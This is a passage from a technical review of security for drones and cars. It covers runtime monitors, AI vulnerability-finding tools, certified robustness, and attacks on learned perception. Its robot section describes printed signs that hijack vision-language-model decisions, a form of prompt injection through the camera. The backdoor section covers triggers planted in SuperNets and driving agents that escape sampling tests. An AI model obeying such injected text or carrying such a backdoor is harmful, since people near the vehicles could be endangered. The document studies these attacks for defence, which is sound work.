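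Cofer and colleagues made the second concession because they thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military aircraft. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, show the harm this can allow. They use "stealthy attack" to mean an attack that does harm through valid commands. They studied two widely used autopilot programs, ArduPilot and PX4, which receive commands through a common protocol, MAVLink.

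One example is a command to open the drone's parachute. According to ArduPilot's documentation, the drone should not be gaining altitude when the parachute opens, but earlier researchers had found that the software did not enforce this rule. An attacker who controlled the ground station could therefore open the parachute during ascent and put the drone at risk. An aircraft that followed the HACMS requirements would still obey the attacker's command.

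In another example, each flight setting is within its permitted range, but the combination is dangerous. The drone may fly normally until a gust of wind makes it lose control. In the last example, waypoints from a failed upload stay in the drone's memory, and the drone later follows them when its operator expects it to be on a new mission. This happened to a pilot by accident, and an attacker might cause it deliberately.

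To stop such attacks, Amorim and colleagues use a runtime monitor called DATUM. It checks each message against rules about the order of commands, their values and the state of the aircraft, and forwards only messages that pass to the autopilot. For the parachute, the rule would require that the drone is not climbing.

With only a monitor in place, an attacker who also controlled the drone's network software could send messages around it. Amorim and colleagues therefore use seL4 to separate the network software from the monitor and the autopilot. The network software can only place messages in a shared area of memory. The monitor checks them before they go any further and rejects harmful commands, which isolation alone would let through.

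In a simulated test of this design, the monitor detected all three attacks. But its rules were written with those attacks in mind, so the test shows that the monitor can enforce its rules, not that the rules cover other harmful commands.

The protection also increased the average message delay from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds for ArduPilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds for PX4. Most of the increase came from the isolation. A drone flying at 20 m/s travels about 14 centimetres in 6.9 milliseconds, so the delay should rarely matter, though a physical drone might perform differently from the simulation.

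Amorim and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can also block useful commands. For example, a skilled operator might open the parachute early to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash. Cofer and colleagues chose not to restrict authorised users because of cases like this. The restriction is probably worthwhile for a delivery company, whose drones have a narrow job and whose operators may have little training, but its value is less clear for a military aircraft.

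The claim that HACMS did not consider harmful valid commands is slightly unfair, because the geofence added in the third phase was a monitor that could override other behaviour. However, the geofence covered only one kind of harm, and the red team violated it on one aircraft.

Some rules are also much harder to check than others. The monitor can use a barometer to check whether the drone is climbing, provided nobody has tampered with the barometer. But checking a rule that the drone must never descend over people requires data on where people are. On the delivery drone, that data would have to come from the learned model that searches the camera picture, which is one of the hardest parts to trust.

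### Anticipating attacks on paper

A monitor can enforce only the rules someone thought to write. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) reports on a wargame at Carnegie Mellon University that examined how well designers anticipate attacks. The system under study was a group of drones that watched the perimeter of a military base. One person supervised the drones through an AI agent that turned instructions into missions, and a learned model searched the camera images for intruders.

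The defenders used a method called STPA-Sec. They listed the losses they wanted to prevent, such as injury or a failure to protect the base, and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. They then worked out which actions by the system could produce those conditions, such as failing to raise an alert when an unidentified person was present. Next, they worked out how an attacker might cause those actions and what defences to add. The attackers used a modified form of the method, but with incomplete knowledge of the system.

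The attackers came up with 21 attacks, 20 of which were relevant to the defenders' design. The defenders had anticipated ten of the 21, and ten at least partly succeeded. The defenders had also overlooked one category of danger, that a drone might become uncontrollable.

One plan, in which intruders disguised themselves as friendly troops, failed because the defenders had given their own troops tags that the drones could recognise. In another, the intruders wore printed patterns designed to hide them from the learned model. The defenders had considered countermeasures, but the wargame could not settle whether these would work, and Walsh and colleagues concluded that this needed a practical test. Because this was a wargame, even the attacks counted as successful were only judged against a design and were never carried out on a working system.

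Walsh and colleagues conclude that the method helps defenders anticipate attacks. The results only partly support this, since the defenders missed just over half of the attacks. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know how many they would have missed without the method. Still, it is much cheaper to discover an attack in a wargame than after the drones are in service.

One successful attack exploited the drones' intended behaviour. A drone automatically left its planned route to investigate anything ambiguous, so the attackers could create something ambiguous in one place and enter at another. The defenders had no countermeasure. The attack required no coding error, stolen key or false command, and a proof that the drones investigate as specified would not have prevented it. A second drone could investigate while the first stays on its route, but another attack on the list involved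 triggering investigations by two drones at once.

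## Automated searches for flaws in ordinary and in verified software

The HACMS red team had six weeks for each trial, and its failure to break in would have been stronger evidence of security after a longer search. Automated tools make long searches much easier. The newest tools combine fuzzing with large language models (AI systems trained on text and code), which can read a program and suggest where it might fail. How many flaws they find depends on how the developers built the program and how thoroughly others have already searched it.

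### Planted flaws in open-source programs

In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew how many there were to find. To get credit for finding one, a system had to supply an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave.

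Together, the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real, unplanted flaws. They wrote patches for 11 of these, all in Java programs. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists six real flaws in C and no patches for them.

DARPA gives the cost as about $152 per task, but it counts every team's successes separately, including each patch and each report. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, which is still cheap compared with an expert's time.

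Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the competition's records afterwards. Some of them work at Georgia Tech, which supplied part of the winning team, so they are not entirely neutral. They raised the count of real flaws to 25, of which the teams patched 12. They also ran an ordinary fuzzer, without a language model, on the programs with planted flaws. It could find 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C, so older methods could have produced a good part of the headline result. Language models helped most when an input had to satisfy complicated rules, such as those of a file format, or when the system had information about which lines of code had recently changed.

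Patching flaws was less reliable than finding them. Zhang and colleagues had experts inspect two simpler AI tools' patches that had passed every automatic test, and 38 per cent of one tool's patches and 46 per cent of the other's were wrong. Even competition systems with high accuracy got 16 to 21 per cent of their patches wrong. Some patches stopped the crash but left its cause in place, for example by limiting how often a faulty loop could repeat. Others changed what the program did, such as one that made an image library produce slightly wrong colours at the edges of pictures. A similarly small error in the code that sets a drone's motor speeds could make the drone crash, so its makers would have to test each patch much more thoroughly than the tools did.

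Five of the competition's 53 challenges did not count towards the score because they had no fuzzing harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. Two of the five used FreeRTOS and lwIP, an operating system and a network library for small embedded devices. The competition therefore gives the least evidence about the kind of software that drones and industrial controllers run.

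### Mythos Preview and its backlog

The AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities within weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an earlier model.

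Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May, security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of the findings that the model rated high or critical in severity. About 91 per cent were real flaws, but only 62 per cent were high or critical.

Much less of this has led to repairs. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) counts the findings of all the company's models up to 2 November 2026.

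| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 (3,225 of them without an outside check) |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers, who look after open-source programs, had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Many are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report more slowly. The backlog is growing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 26,153 candidates and 421 patches on the same dashboard in September. Between then and November, Anthropic added about 57 candidates for every flaw maintainers patched.

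Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, doubts the share of its findings that Anthropic calls real, because Anthropic's public list contained more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. The dashboard's definition may explain some of the gap, since it includes findings that maintainers won't fix because they involve attacks the maintainers don't intend to resist. Garrity also found that, where both had rated severity, Anthropic's model rated 91.5 per cent of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3 per cent.

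In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) finds "something fishy about the data" and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of publishing details. He also denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but outsiders therefore cannot check most of the total. The 629 patches are firmer evidence, and they alone represent a great many real flaws in widely used software.

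About 95 of the flaws on the dashboard have entries in CVE, the public register of vulnerabilities, and roughly 70 per cent of those are memory errors. A memory-safe language would have prevented most of these errors, but perhaps not all, since one is in a file written in Rust, a memory-safe language that lets programmers switch off some of its checks in marked sections. Memory errors may be overrepresented, because automatic tools recognise them more easily than most other mistakes.

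Thirteen of the entries concern wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and seven of those are mistakes in the cryptographic logic. One let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a computer's identity. A similar flaw in the delivery drone's cryptographic component could let a stranger issue commands, even if the component had no memory errors and its isolation worked as intended.

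### A program that others had already searched

Anthropic's model found much less in curl, a program for transferring data over networks that runs in phones, cars and many other devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, describes a May 2026 scan of about 178,000 lines of code. The model's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug.

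Curl was an unusually hard target. Its developers had fuzzed it for years, and over the previous eight to ten months other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes, probably including a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mainly marketing, though he accepted that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find. He also thinks AI tools in general find far more than traditional code analysers, and that projects which don't use them leave flaws for attackers to find.

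curl's next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, many more than the May scan alone suggested. Stenberg (2026) called this a record for a single release. The vulnerabilities came from several searches. Security Affairs' *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (2026) credits six of them to the AI security company AISLE. One of AISLE's finds, a flaw dating from 2001, let curl keep using an open connection after the user had changed the certificate that identifies them. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits also spent a week on the code, apparently with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. By 12 June, Stenberg's team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability (*[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*).

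In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced 22 more vulnerabilities for the 14 October release, one of them significant enough to bring its date forward.

The May scan reported no memory errors, but the June release fixed at least one, in which curl freed the same memory twice. That error was probably in the code the model had searched. Curl's developers have good reason to keep searching with different tools, because one tool may find flaws that another missed. Most of the flaws were minor, however, so counting them overstates the danger to curl's users.

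### Searching verified software

*lean-zip* is a program for compressing and decompressing files, written in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. Ten AI agents wrote the program and its proofs. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte with lean-zip and then decompressing it returns the original data.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it in 2026. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent doing the search would not give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, or 105.8 million executions. It also wrote 48 hostile files modelled on past vulnerabilities in zlib, the standard program of this kind.

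The search found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. When a program requires space for n bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. A 64-bit integer cannot exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n has that value, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them. A malicious 156-byte file could trigger this error.

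A second flaw was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, a part for which nobody had written proofs. It accepted a file's stated size without checking it, so a tiny file with an enormous stated size made the program run out of memory and crash.

The author compares this with the 2011 test of C compilers by Yang and colleagues, which found bugs outside CompCert's verified middle but none in it. The red team's results for the HACMS vehicles were similar. In all of these tests, searchers found the remaining flaws beside or beneath the verified code, or in a specification that did not match what people wanted. Anyone with a limited budget for testing verified software should therefore spend most of it on those areas.

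The lean-zip test is weaker evidence for the proofs than it looks. The author did not run the same search on ordinary zlib, which people have tested for decades and which might also have survived 19 hours. The theorem about recovering the original data does not explain the result either, because it covers files that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker would write a file that no compressor produced. On such files, Lean's built-in checks, rather than the proofs, provide at least part of the protection against memory errors.

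### Cheaper attacks

Attackers can use the same kinds of tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on simulated attacks that require a long series of steps. According to Anthropic, the institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulations. This shows that a model can carry out a whole attack, but not how often it would succeed against a real organisation watching for intruders.

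Anthropic describes two other abilities that may matter more for industrial equipment. The model can find ways to attack programs without their source code, so keeping the code secret protects manufacturers less. It can also write a working attack for a known flaw that many users have not yet patched. A published patch reveals where the flaw is, and a plant operator may need months to install it. Finding and fixing a flaw can therefore make machines that are slow to update less safe until the patch is installed.

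### Proofs written by AI

If AI makes software easier to prove correct as well as easier to attack, designers could respond by verifying more of it. A system built by He and colleagues proved up to 77.6 per cent of the seL4 theorems in its benchmark, which is the best evidence that this may be possible. A language model suggests the next step of a proof, a proof assistant checks it, and other tools discard steps that lead nowhere. Errors by the model do not result in faulty proofs being accepted, because the proof assistant rejects them.

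The model proved nearly 70 per cent of the theorems from parts of the project that it had not trained on, so it was not merely repeating proofs it had seen. It found most of its proofs within ten minutes. Another small model proved 52 per cent of a different set of 660 theorems, drawn from parts of the proof that the seL4 project designates as important.

The success rate fell to about 20 per cent for theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. As a result, the theorems that He and colleagues' system proved account for only 36 per cent of the lines of proof in the benchmark. If the work had been proportional to the number of lines, the system would have saved about seven of the 20 person-years that seL4's proof took. The real saving would probably have been smaller, because the system mostly proved the easier theorems.

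He and colleagues also estimate that their system would reduce the work of writing proofs by about 80 per cent if experts wrote the first part of each proof when the machine needed help. But this average gives a one-line proof the same weight as a hundred-line proof, and nearly all of the 80 per cent comes from theorems the system could prove without help.

The benchmark also leaves out some of the hardest work. It supplies each theorem to prove, together with a library of earlier results, many of which exist because an expert saw that they would be useful. In a new project, somebody would first have to think of the invariants, which took most of the labour on seL4, and write the specification. The agents that built lean-zip did produce a complete program with proofs, but a compression program has an unusually simple requirement, which is to give back the data it received.

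### Repairs and specifications

Automated searches are inexpensive, which is a good reason to test continuously. Developers can run the same tools as attackers before each release and on old programs that nobody will rewrite. Anthropic expects this to make software much safer in the long run, but warns of a dangerous period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly.

But easier searching also makes good design more valuable, because it gives attackers more ways into badly designed programs. AI may make redesign easier too. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg mentions two recent attempts to rewrite curl in Rust and says he had been waiting for someone to show that AI made this possible. A rewrite could remove many memory errors, but a faithful copy would still have the flaw from 2001, because that flaw, using the wrong certificate, is a mistake in the program's logic.

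Once finding flaws takes little effort, the speed of repair determines how long they stay open. Suppose a search of the delivery drone's software finds 200 flaws, and new code adds four a month. The company can patch ten a month, so the backlog shrinks by six a month and takes about 33 months to clear. A better search tool would not help, because the company already knows about more flaws than it can fix. The alternative in the table is a memory-safe rewrite that removes 70 per cent of both old and new flaws, roughly the share of flaws in Anthropic's public list that are memory errors.

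| Drone software | Time to clear the backlog if every patch works | If one patch in five fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: 200 flaws, 4 new ones a month | 33 months | 50 months |
| Memory-safe: 60 flaws, 1.2 new ones a month | 7 months | 9 months |

The table does not include the time the rewrite would take or the new mistakes it could introduce. If the developers of the ordinary software added ten flaws a month, they would never clear the backlog.

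AI could also speed up the repairs. Companies used another of Anthropic's models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to the companies owning the code. A drone manufacturer that owns its software might write patches as quickly, but its engineers would still have to check that the aircraft flew properly with each patch and then install the patch on every drone. If those steps take most of the time, writing patches faster with AI will make little difference, and the case for removing flaws before sale will be stronger.

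Proofs have a different bottleneck, which is the need for a specification. For lean-zip, one line of logic states most of what a user wants. Nobody has a comparable line for "land somewhere safe", so even if proofs took no effort to produce, they would not establish that the drone chooses its landing places well.

Automated testing also depends on a definition of failure. A fuzzer can search for memory errors in almost any program because a crash is easy to recognise. But if a drone lands in a playground without its software crashing, the fuzzer will record a normal run. To search for bad landings, somebody has to define them and build a simulator that can detect them. The definition could then serve both as a rule for the fuzzer to check and as part of a specification for a proof.

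## Attack experiments on learned perception and on robots guided by language models

Nobody can write a complete definition of a safe landing place for a drone's learned model, or of a pedestrian for a car's. A pedestrian may be a child in a costume, a man pushing a bicycle or a pair of legs visible behind a van. Engineers cannot turn that variety into rules, so they train models on labelled pictures instead. The pictures serve as a specification, but only for scenes that resemble them.

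Engineers can prove little about what a learned perception model will recognize. They can verify that the program running the model does its arithmetic correctly, but the model can still fail to detect a child. The requirements they can state exactly are much narrower than detecting a child. One is that the model's answer should stay the same when the picture changes slightly.

### Adversarial inputs and adaptive attacks

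An adversarial input is an input altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) describe the standard case in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The attacker takes an image x that the model classifies correctly and finds a change δ so small that x + δ looks the same to a person but gets a different label. Outdoors, attackers can rarely control every pixel, so they often use a patch, such as the printed sheet in the playground. A patch is a printed pattern that may be conspicuous but covers only part of the picture.

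According to Cohen and colleagues, adversarial training is the most successful defence that comes without a proof of robustness. Developers attack their own model during training and add the pictures that fool it to the training set. This is continuous testing during development, so a failed attack may only mean that the attack was too weak.

Suppose the drone's makers add a filter that blurs each picture slightly before it reaches the model. The filter will probably stop an attack that relies on fine detail, but an attacker who knows about it can search for a pattern that survives blurring. Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack. A test without one is weak evidence that a defence works, so testers need to know how the defence works. The HACMS managers followed the same rule when they gave the red team the source code.

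Cohen and colleagues report that by 2019, stronger attackers had broken most of the defences supported only by experiments. These failures led some researchers to look for guarantees that hold against every attack up to a stated size, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

### A guarantee from random noise

Certified robustness is a proof that a model's output stays the same for every input change below a stated size. Cohen and colleagues obtain it by randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier f into a second classifier g. To classify an image, g adds random noise to every pixel, records f's answer, repeats this many times with fresh noise and returns the most frequent answer. In symbols, g(x) is the class c that maximises

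P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

and σ sets the amount of noise. Suppose f gives the leading answer with probability at least pA, and any other answer with probability at most pB. Then g gives the same answer for every image closer to x than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

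The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. The noisy copies of x form a cloud, and f classifies 90 per cent of it correctly. The attacker's change moves the whole cloud a distance ‖δ‖. In the worst case, all of f's errors lie on the far side of a flat boundary, and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards it. The share classified correctly then falls from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than 1.28σ, or 0.64 for σ = 0.5. Because the argument assumes the worst possible f, an adaptive attacker gains nothing from studying the real one.

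The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel and colour channel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 brightness values. Changing each by 0.5 gives a distance of √(7,500 × 0.25), or about 43, which is 68 times the certified radius of 0.64. Spread evenly over the patch, that radius allows each value to change by only about two brightness levels out of 255. The certificate therefore protects against invisible tampering, but an attacker who can print a patch has no need to keep the changes invisible.

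Accuracy falls as the certified radius grows. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 per cent of test images at a radius of 0.5, using a model that was right 67 per cent of the time without an attack. At a radius of 3, which needed more noise, they certified 12 per cent, and accuracy without an attack was 44 per cent.

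The method is also slow. It needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the model for each image, according to *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a competing method. At 10,000 runs per image, a drone camera taking 30 pictures a second would need 300,000 runs a second. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a variant that is nearly ten times faster, but it would still require a lot of computing power for a small aircraft.

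*LipNeXt* also objects that smoothing estimates pA from samples, so it may certify an image wrongly, usually with a probability below 0.1 per cent. The paper concludes that this rules smoothing out for security-critical uses, which seems too strict when around half of the images get no certificate. Methods that avoid sampling are also limited. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still evaluates its certificates on handwritten digits and other very small pictures.

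### Certificates against patches

Patches need a different kind of certificate, one that holds for anything the attacker prints within a limited area. PatchCleanser, a widely used method, covers parts of the picture with blank masks, positioned so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it.

Suppose the model classifies the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch, the mask that hides it leaves only parts of the clean picture visible, so the model answers correctly whichever second mask is added. If a different first mask leads to a wrong answer, adding the mask that hides the patch changes that answer, which shows that it was wrong. The defence therefore returns the correct answer whatever the patch looks like.

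*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser achieves 83.9 per cent accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 62.1 per cent certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the image. This guarantee is far more useful against an attacker with a printer than a radius of 0.64, but the patches are small. *CertMask* (2025) follows the usual practice of testing patches that cover 1 to 3 per cent of an ImageNet image. The 50-by-50-pixel patch in the earlier calculation would cover 5 per cent of an image at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels.

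Good results on photographs may not carry over to road signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found that the original PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7 or 4.8 per cent of sign pictures, depending on the model, against a patch covering 2.4 per cent of the picture. On a sign picture 75 centimetres across, that patch would be a square less than 12 centimetres wide. The models had not been trained on masked signs and often misclassified them. Training on masked pictures raised the certified share to 53.5 and 60.0 per cent and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by at most 2.4 percentage points.

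The same experiment also shows how a certificate differs from a test. The patches were made to attack the undefended model, so the measured accuracy of 80.9 and 85.7 per cent under attack might fall against an adaptive attacker. The certified figures would still hold because they cover any patch of that size. However, all the patches were digital, and each certificate required 666 runs of the model.

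Detecting a patch is easier than recovering the right answer despite it. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a detector that can certify almost all the pictures its model classifies correctly, including traffic signs, for patches covering about 2 per cent of the picture. But a car that detects only that something is wrong with a sign still needs a safe way to respond.

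Most of these figures are for clean test pictures, but a vehicle has only its current picture, which may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) works on certificates for that situation. As the drone descends, it has a further difficulty because the printed sheet fills more of its view. A sheet that covers 2 per cent of the picture from 20 metres covers 8 per cent from 10 metres.

### Printed text that changes a robot's decision

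Some newer robots choose what to do next using a vision-language model, which takes pictures and written instructions and answers in text. Such a model can read, so an attacker can try to influence it with legible words. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on three tasks: a drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing, a driving system choosing its next action, and another drone finding a particular police car.

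The attackers could send pictures to the target model and see its answers. They knew the task and the model's standing instructions, but they could not tamper with the vehicle or its software. A search program varied the wording and appearance of a sign until it worked across a set of pictures. Burbano and colleagues then tested the signs on pictures the search had not used. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the answer the attackers wanted.

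| Task | GPT-4o, pictures used in the search | GPT-4o, new pictures | InternVL, new pictures | InternVL, new pictures, no sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a landing roof | 72.8% | 71.4% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Choose a driving action | 81.8% | 81.9% | 51.3% | 33.1% |
| Find the police car | 92.0% | 91.0% | 66.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-4o is a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL is a smaller model that anyone can download. InternVL often gave the attackers' answer even with no sign present (last column), so its results overstate the effect of the signs. GPT-4o almost never gave that answer without a sign on these pictures. The signs probably worked better on GPT-4o because it reads text more accurately, so the more capable model was easier to mislead.

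Simply holding up a sign often failed. In one scene with pedestrians crossing, the driving system correctly chose to stop despite a sign telling it to go, but the same word in different colours changed its decision. In the landing task with GPT-4o, well-chosen words succeeded 25.5 per cent of the time in plain black and white, and 72.8 per cent when the search also chose the colours. Poorly chosen words in good colours succeeded only 6.3 per cent of the time.

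Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the model's answers steered the drone and so affected what its camera recorded next. The drone chose between two neighbouring roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof without the attack, but when the attackers put a sign on the debris-covered roof describing it as safe, the drone landed there in 92 per cent of runs.

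The last experiment used printed signs and a small robotic vehicle whose path was blocked by another vehicle. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly commanded it to proceed for 4 per cent of the camera images. This rose to 88 per cent with a sign on the obstacle and 92.5 per cent with a sign beside the road. In one case, the model's explanation included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by the claim that the sign showed it was safe.

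These results come from little more than a hundred source pictures and two models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently. But GPT-4o read the signs correctly, so the flaw does not depend on a misreading. It is more like the design flaw of a radio link that accepts orders from anyone, except that here the orders arrive through the camera. Certifying that a model withstands small changes to the picture does not address this flaw.

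### Sign attacks on cars already on sale

Laboratory attacks on a model may exaggerate the danger to a whole car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from best-selling US brands against published attacks meant to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs. Because the manufacturers keep their software secret, the researchers designed the stickers on publicly available sign-recognition models and checked whether they also worked on the cars.

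Wang and colleagues tested 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car, and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. When they repeated the attacks on the public models, they had roughly matched or exceeded the original success rates, so faulty replication does not explain the gap. The attacks that worked on the cars were completely reliable against the functions they affected.

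One likely reason for the failures is that many commercial systems store a sign's type and position once they detect it, and keep them until the car has passed. To hide the sign, an attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when the system might detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

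The same memory makes it easier to fake a sign, because one false detection is enough. An attack that succeeds in 10 per cent of camera frames would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 frames if the frames were independent. Real frames resemble one another, so the true figures would be less extreme. Wang and colleagues still calculated differences of at least 93.8 percentage points between attacks that fake a sign and attacks that hide one. Some hiding attacks with published success rates of 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less once they took the memory into account, even when the attacker knew everything about the model.

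This is the best evidence that experiments on isolated models can mislead. It also casts doubt on how widely earlier results apply. For example, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently deceived a commercial system in real driving. But the 28 failures do not show that the cars are secure, because the test was not adaptive. The attackers had designed their stickers for other models and did not know about the memory, whereas someone who bought one of these cars could try hundreds of stickers on it.

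### A planted fault that ordinary tests miss

An attacker who can interfere with a model's training can plant a fault, often called a backdoor, that stays inactive until a chosen mark appears in the image. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) planted backdoors in SuperNets, models that contain many overlapping smaller networks, up to 10¹⁹ in one design. A vehicle could use a large, accurate network when it drives slowly in a storm and a small, fast one in sunshine. The attack confines the backdoor mostly to one of these networks, so a model that passes tests in sunshine can still fail in a storm when the mark appears.

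Oygenblik and colleagues added a coloured square to 10 per cent of the training pictures and gave those pictures a false label. An ordinary backdoor spread to all 1,000 networks they sampled, so testing any one of them would have revealed it. VillainNet adds a penalty during training that keeps networks other than the target behaving normally. The penalty is stronger for networks that resemble the target less. When the target network was running, it gave the attackers' label to 75 to 99.6 per cent of traffic-sign pictures with the square. The model still classified about 95 per cent of unmarked signs correctly.

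In the hardest case, only four of the 1,000 sampled networks showed the fault clearly. Oygenblik and colleagues conclude that a tester would have to sample 250 networks to find one of them, and 66 in an average case. Those figures are averages, so a tester could need more. By the rule of three, a tester in the hardest case would need about 750 samples to be 95 per cent sure of including a faulty network. Even then, the tester would need a way to recognise the fault without knowing what the mark looks like.

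A manufacturer could avoid most of this search by limiting the vehicle to ten fixed networks and testing all ten. That would give up some of the flexibility that makes SuperNets attractive but eliminate most of the networks where an attack could be hidden.

The experiments tested image classifiers on two image datasets and involved no vehicles. Publicity from Georgia Tech, where most of the researchers work, nevertheless suggested that attackers could take over a self-driving taxi and hold its passengers hostage. The attacker would also need access to the training process, for instance through a model that a company downloads from someone else.

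Chen et al. (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents*, planted backdoors in five learned driving systems. The trigger was a pattern of movement by surrounding vehicles rather than a mark. They also trained the systems to ignore similar patterns, so a tester who tried a pattern close to the trigger would see nothing unusual.

### Keeping words and errors away from the controls

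One defense against the printed signs is to treat text in a scene as data. The robot could use a sign's words to describe its surroundings but take instructions only from its operator. This is difficult with current models because they convert the picture and the operator's instructions into the same internal form before producing an answer, with nothing like seL4's barrier to separate the two.

Designers could remove all text from the picture or require a digital signature on every instruction. Burbano and colleagues think both would work only in very restricted settings. A car has to obey a road worker's sign, and the road worker has no cryptographic key. They conclude that a robot must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and mission. They also suggest filters, further training and certificates like those for patches, but leave all of these for future work. The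 record of earlier defences is a reason for caution until someone tests these against adaptive attackers.

Combining different kinds of sensors can help, within the limits that control theory sets. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and they fail independently, together they will miss about one in a million. A paper sign does not change a radar reading. But radar cannot read a stop sign, so adding radar protects obstacle detection more than it protects compliance with traffic rules.

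The most promising defense is probably to check the robot's plan outside the model, as runtime monitors do. In the small-vehicle experiment, a monitor that measured the distance ahead could have blocked the command to proceed, regardless of the sign. A laser scanner could check that a roof is flat before the drone commits to landing. But in another of Burbano and colleagues' tests, a sign made the driving system choose a left turn while pedestrians were crossing. A monitor would need its own learned model to block that command. If that model were trained differently, the attacker would at least have to deceive both.

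### Proofs about the world outside the computer

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes developing checks of this kind into proofs. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. The system itself can remain a learned model that nobody understands, because the proof can be about its outputs.

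The braking monitor is a small example. Its world model is the equation for stopping distance, its specification is that the car does not reach the obstacle, and the verification is simple algebra. Engineers have built such models by hand for some aircraft and car controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to go much further, partly by having AI write the world models for people to audit.

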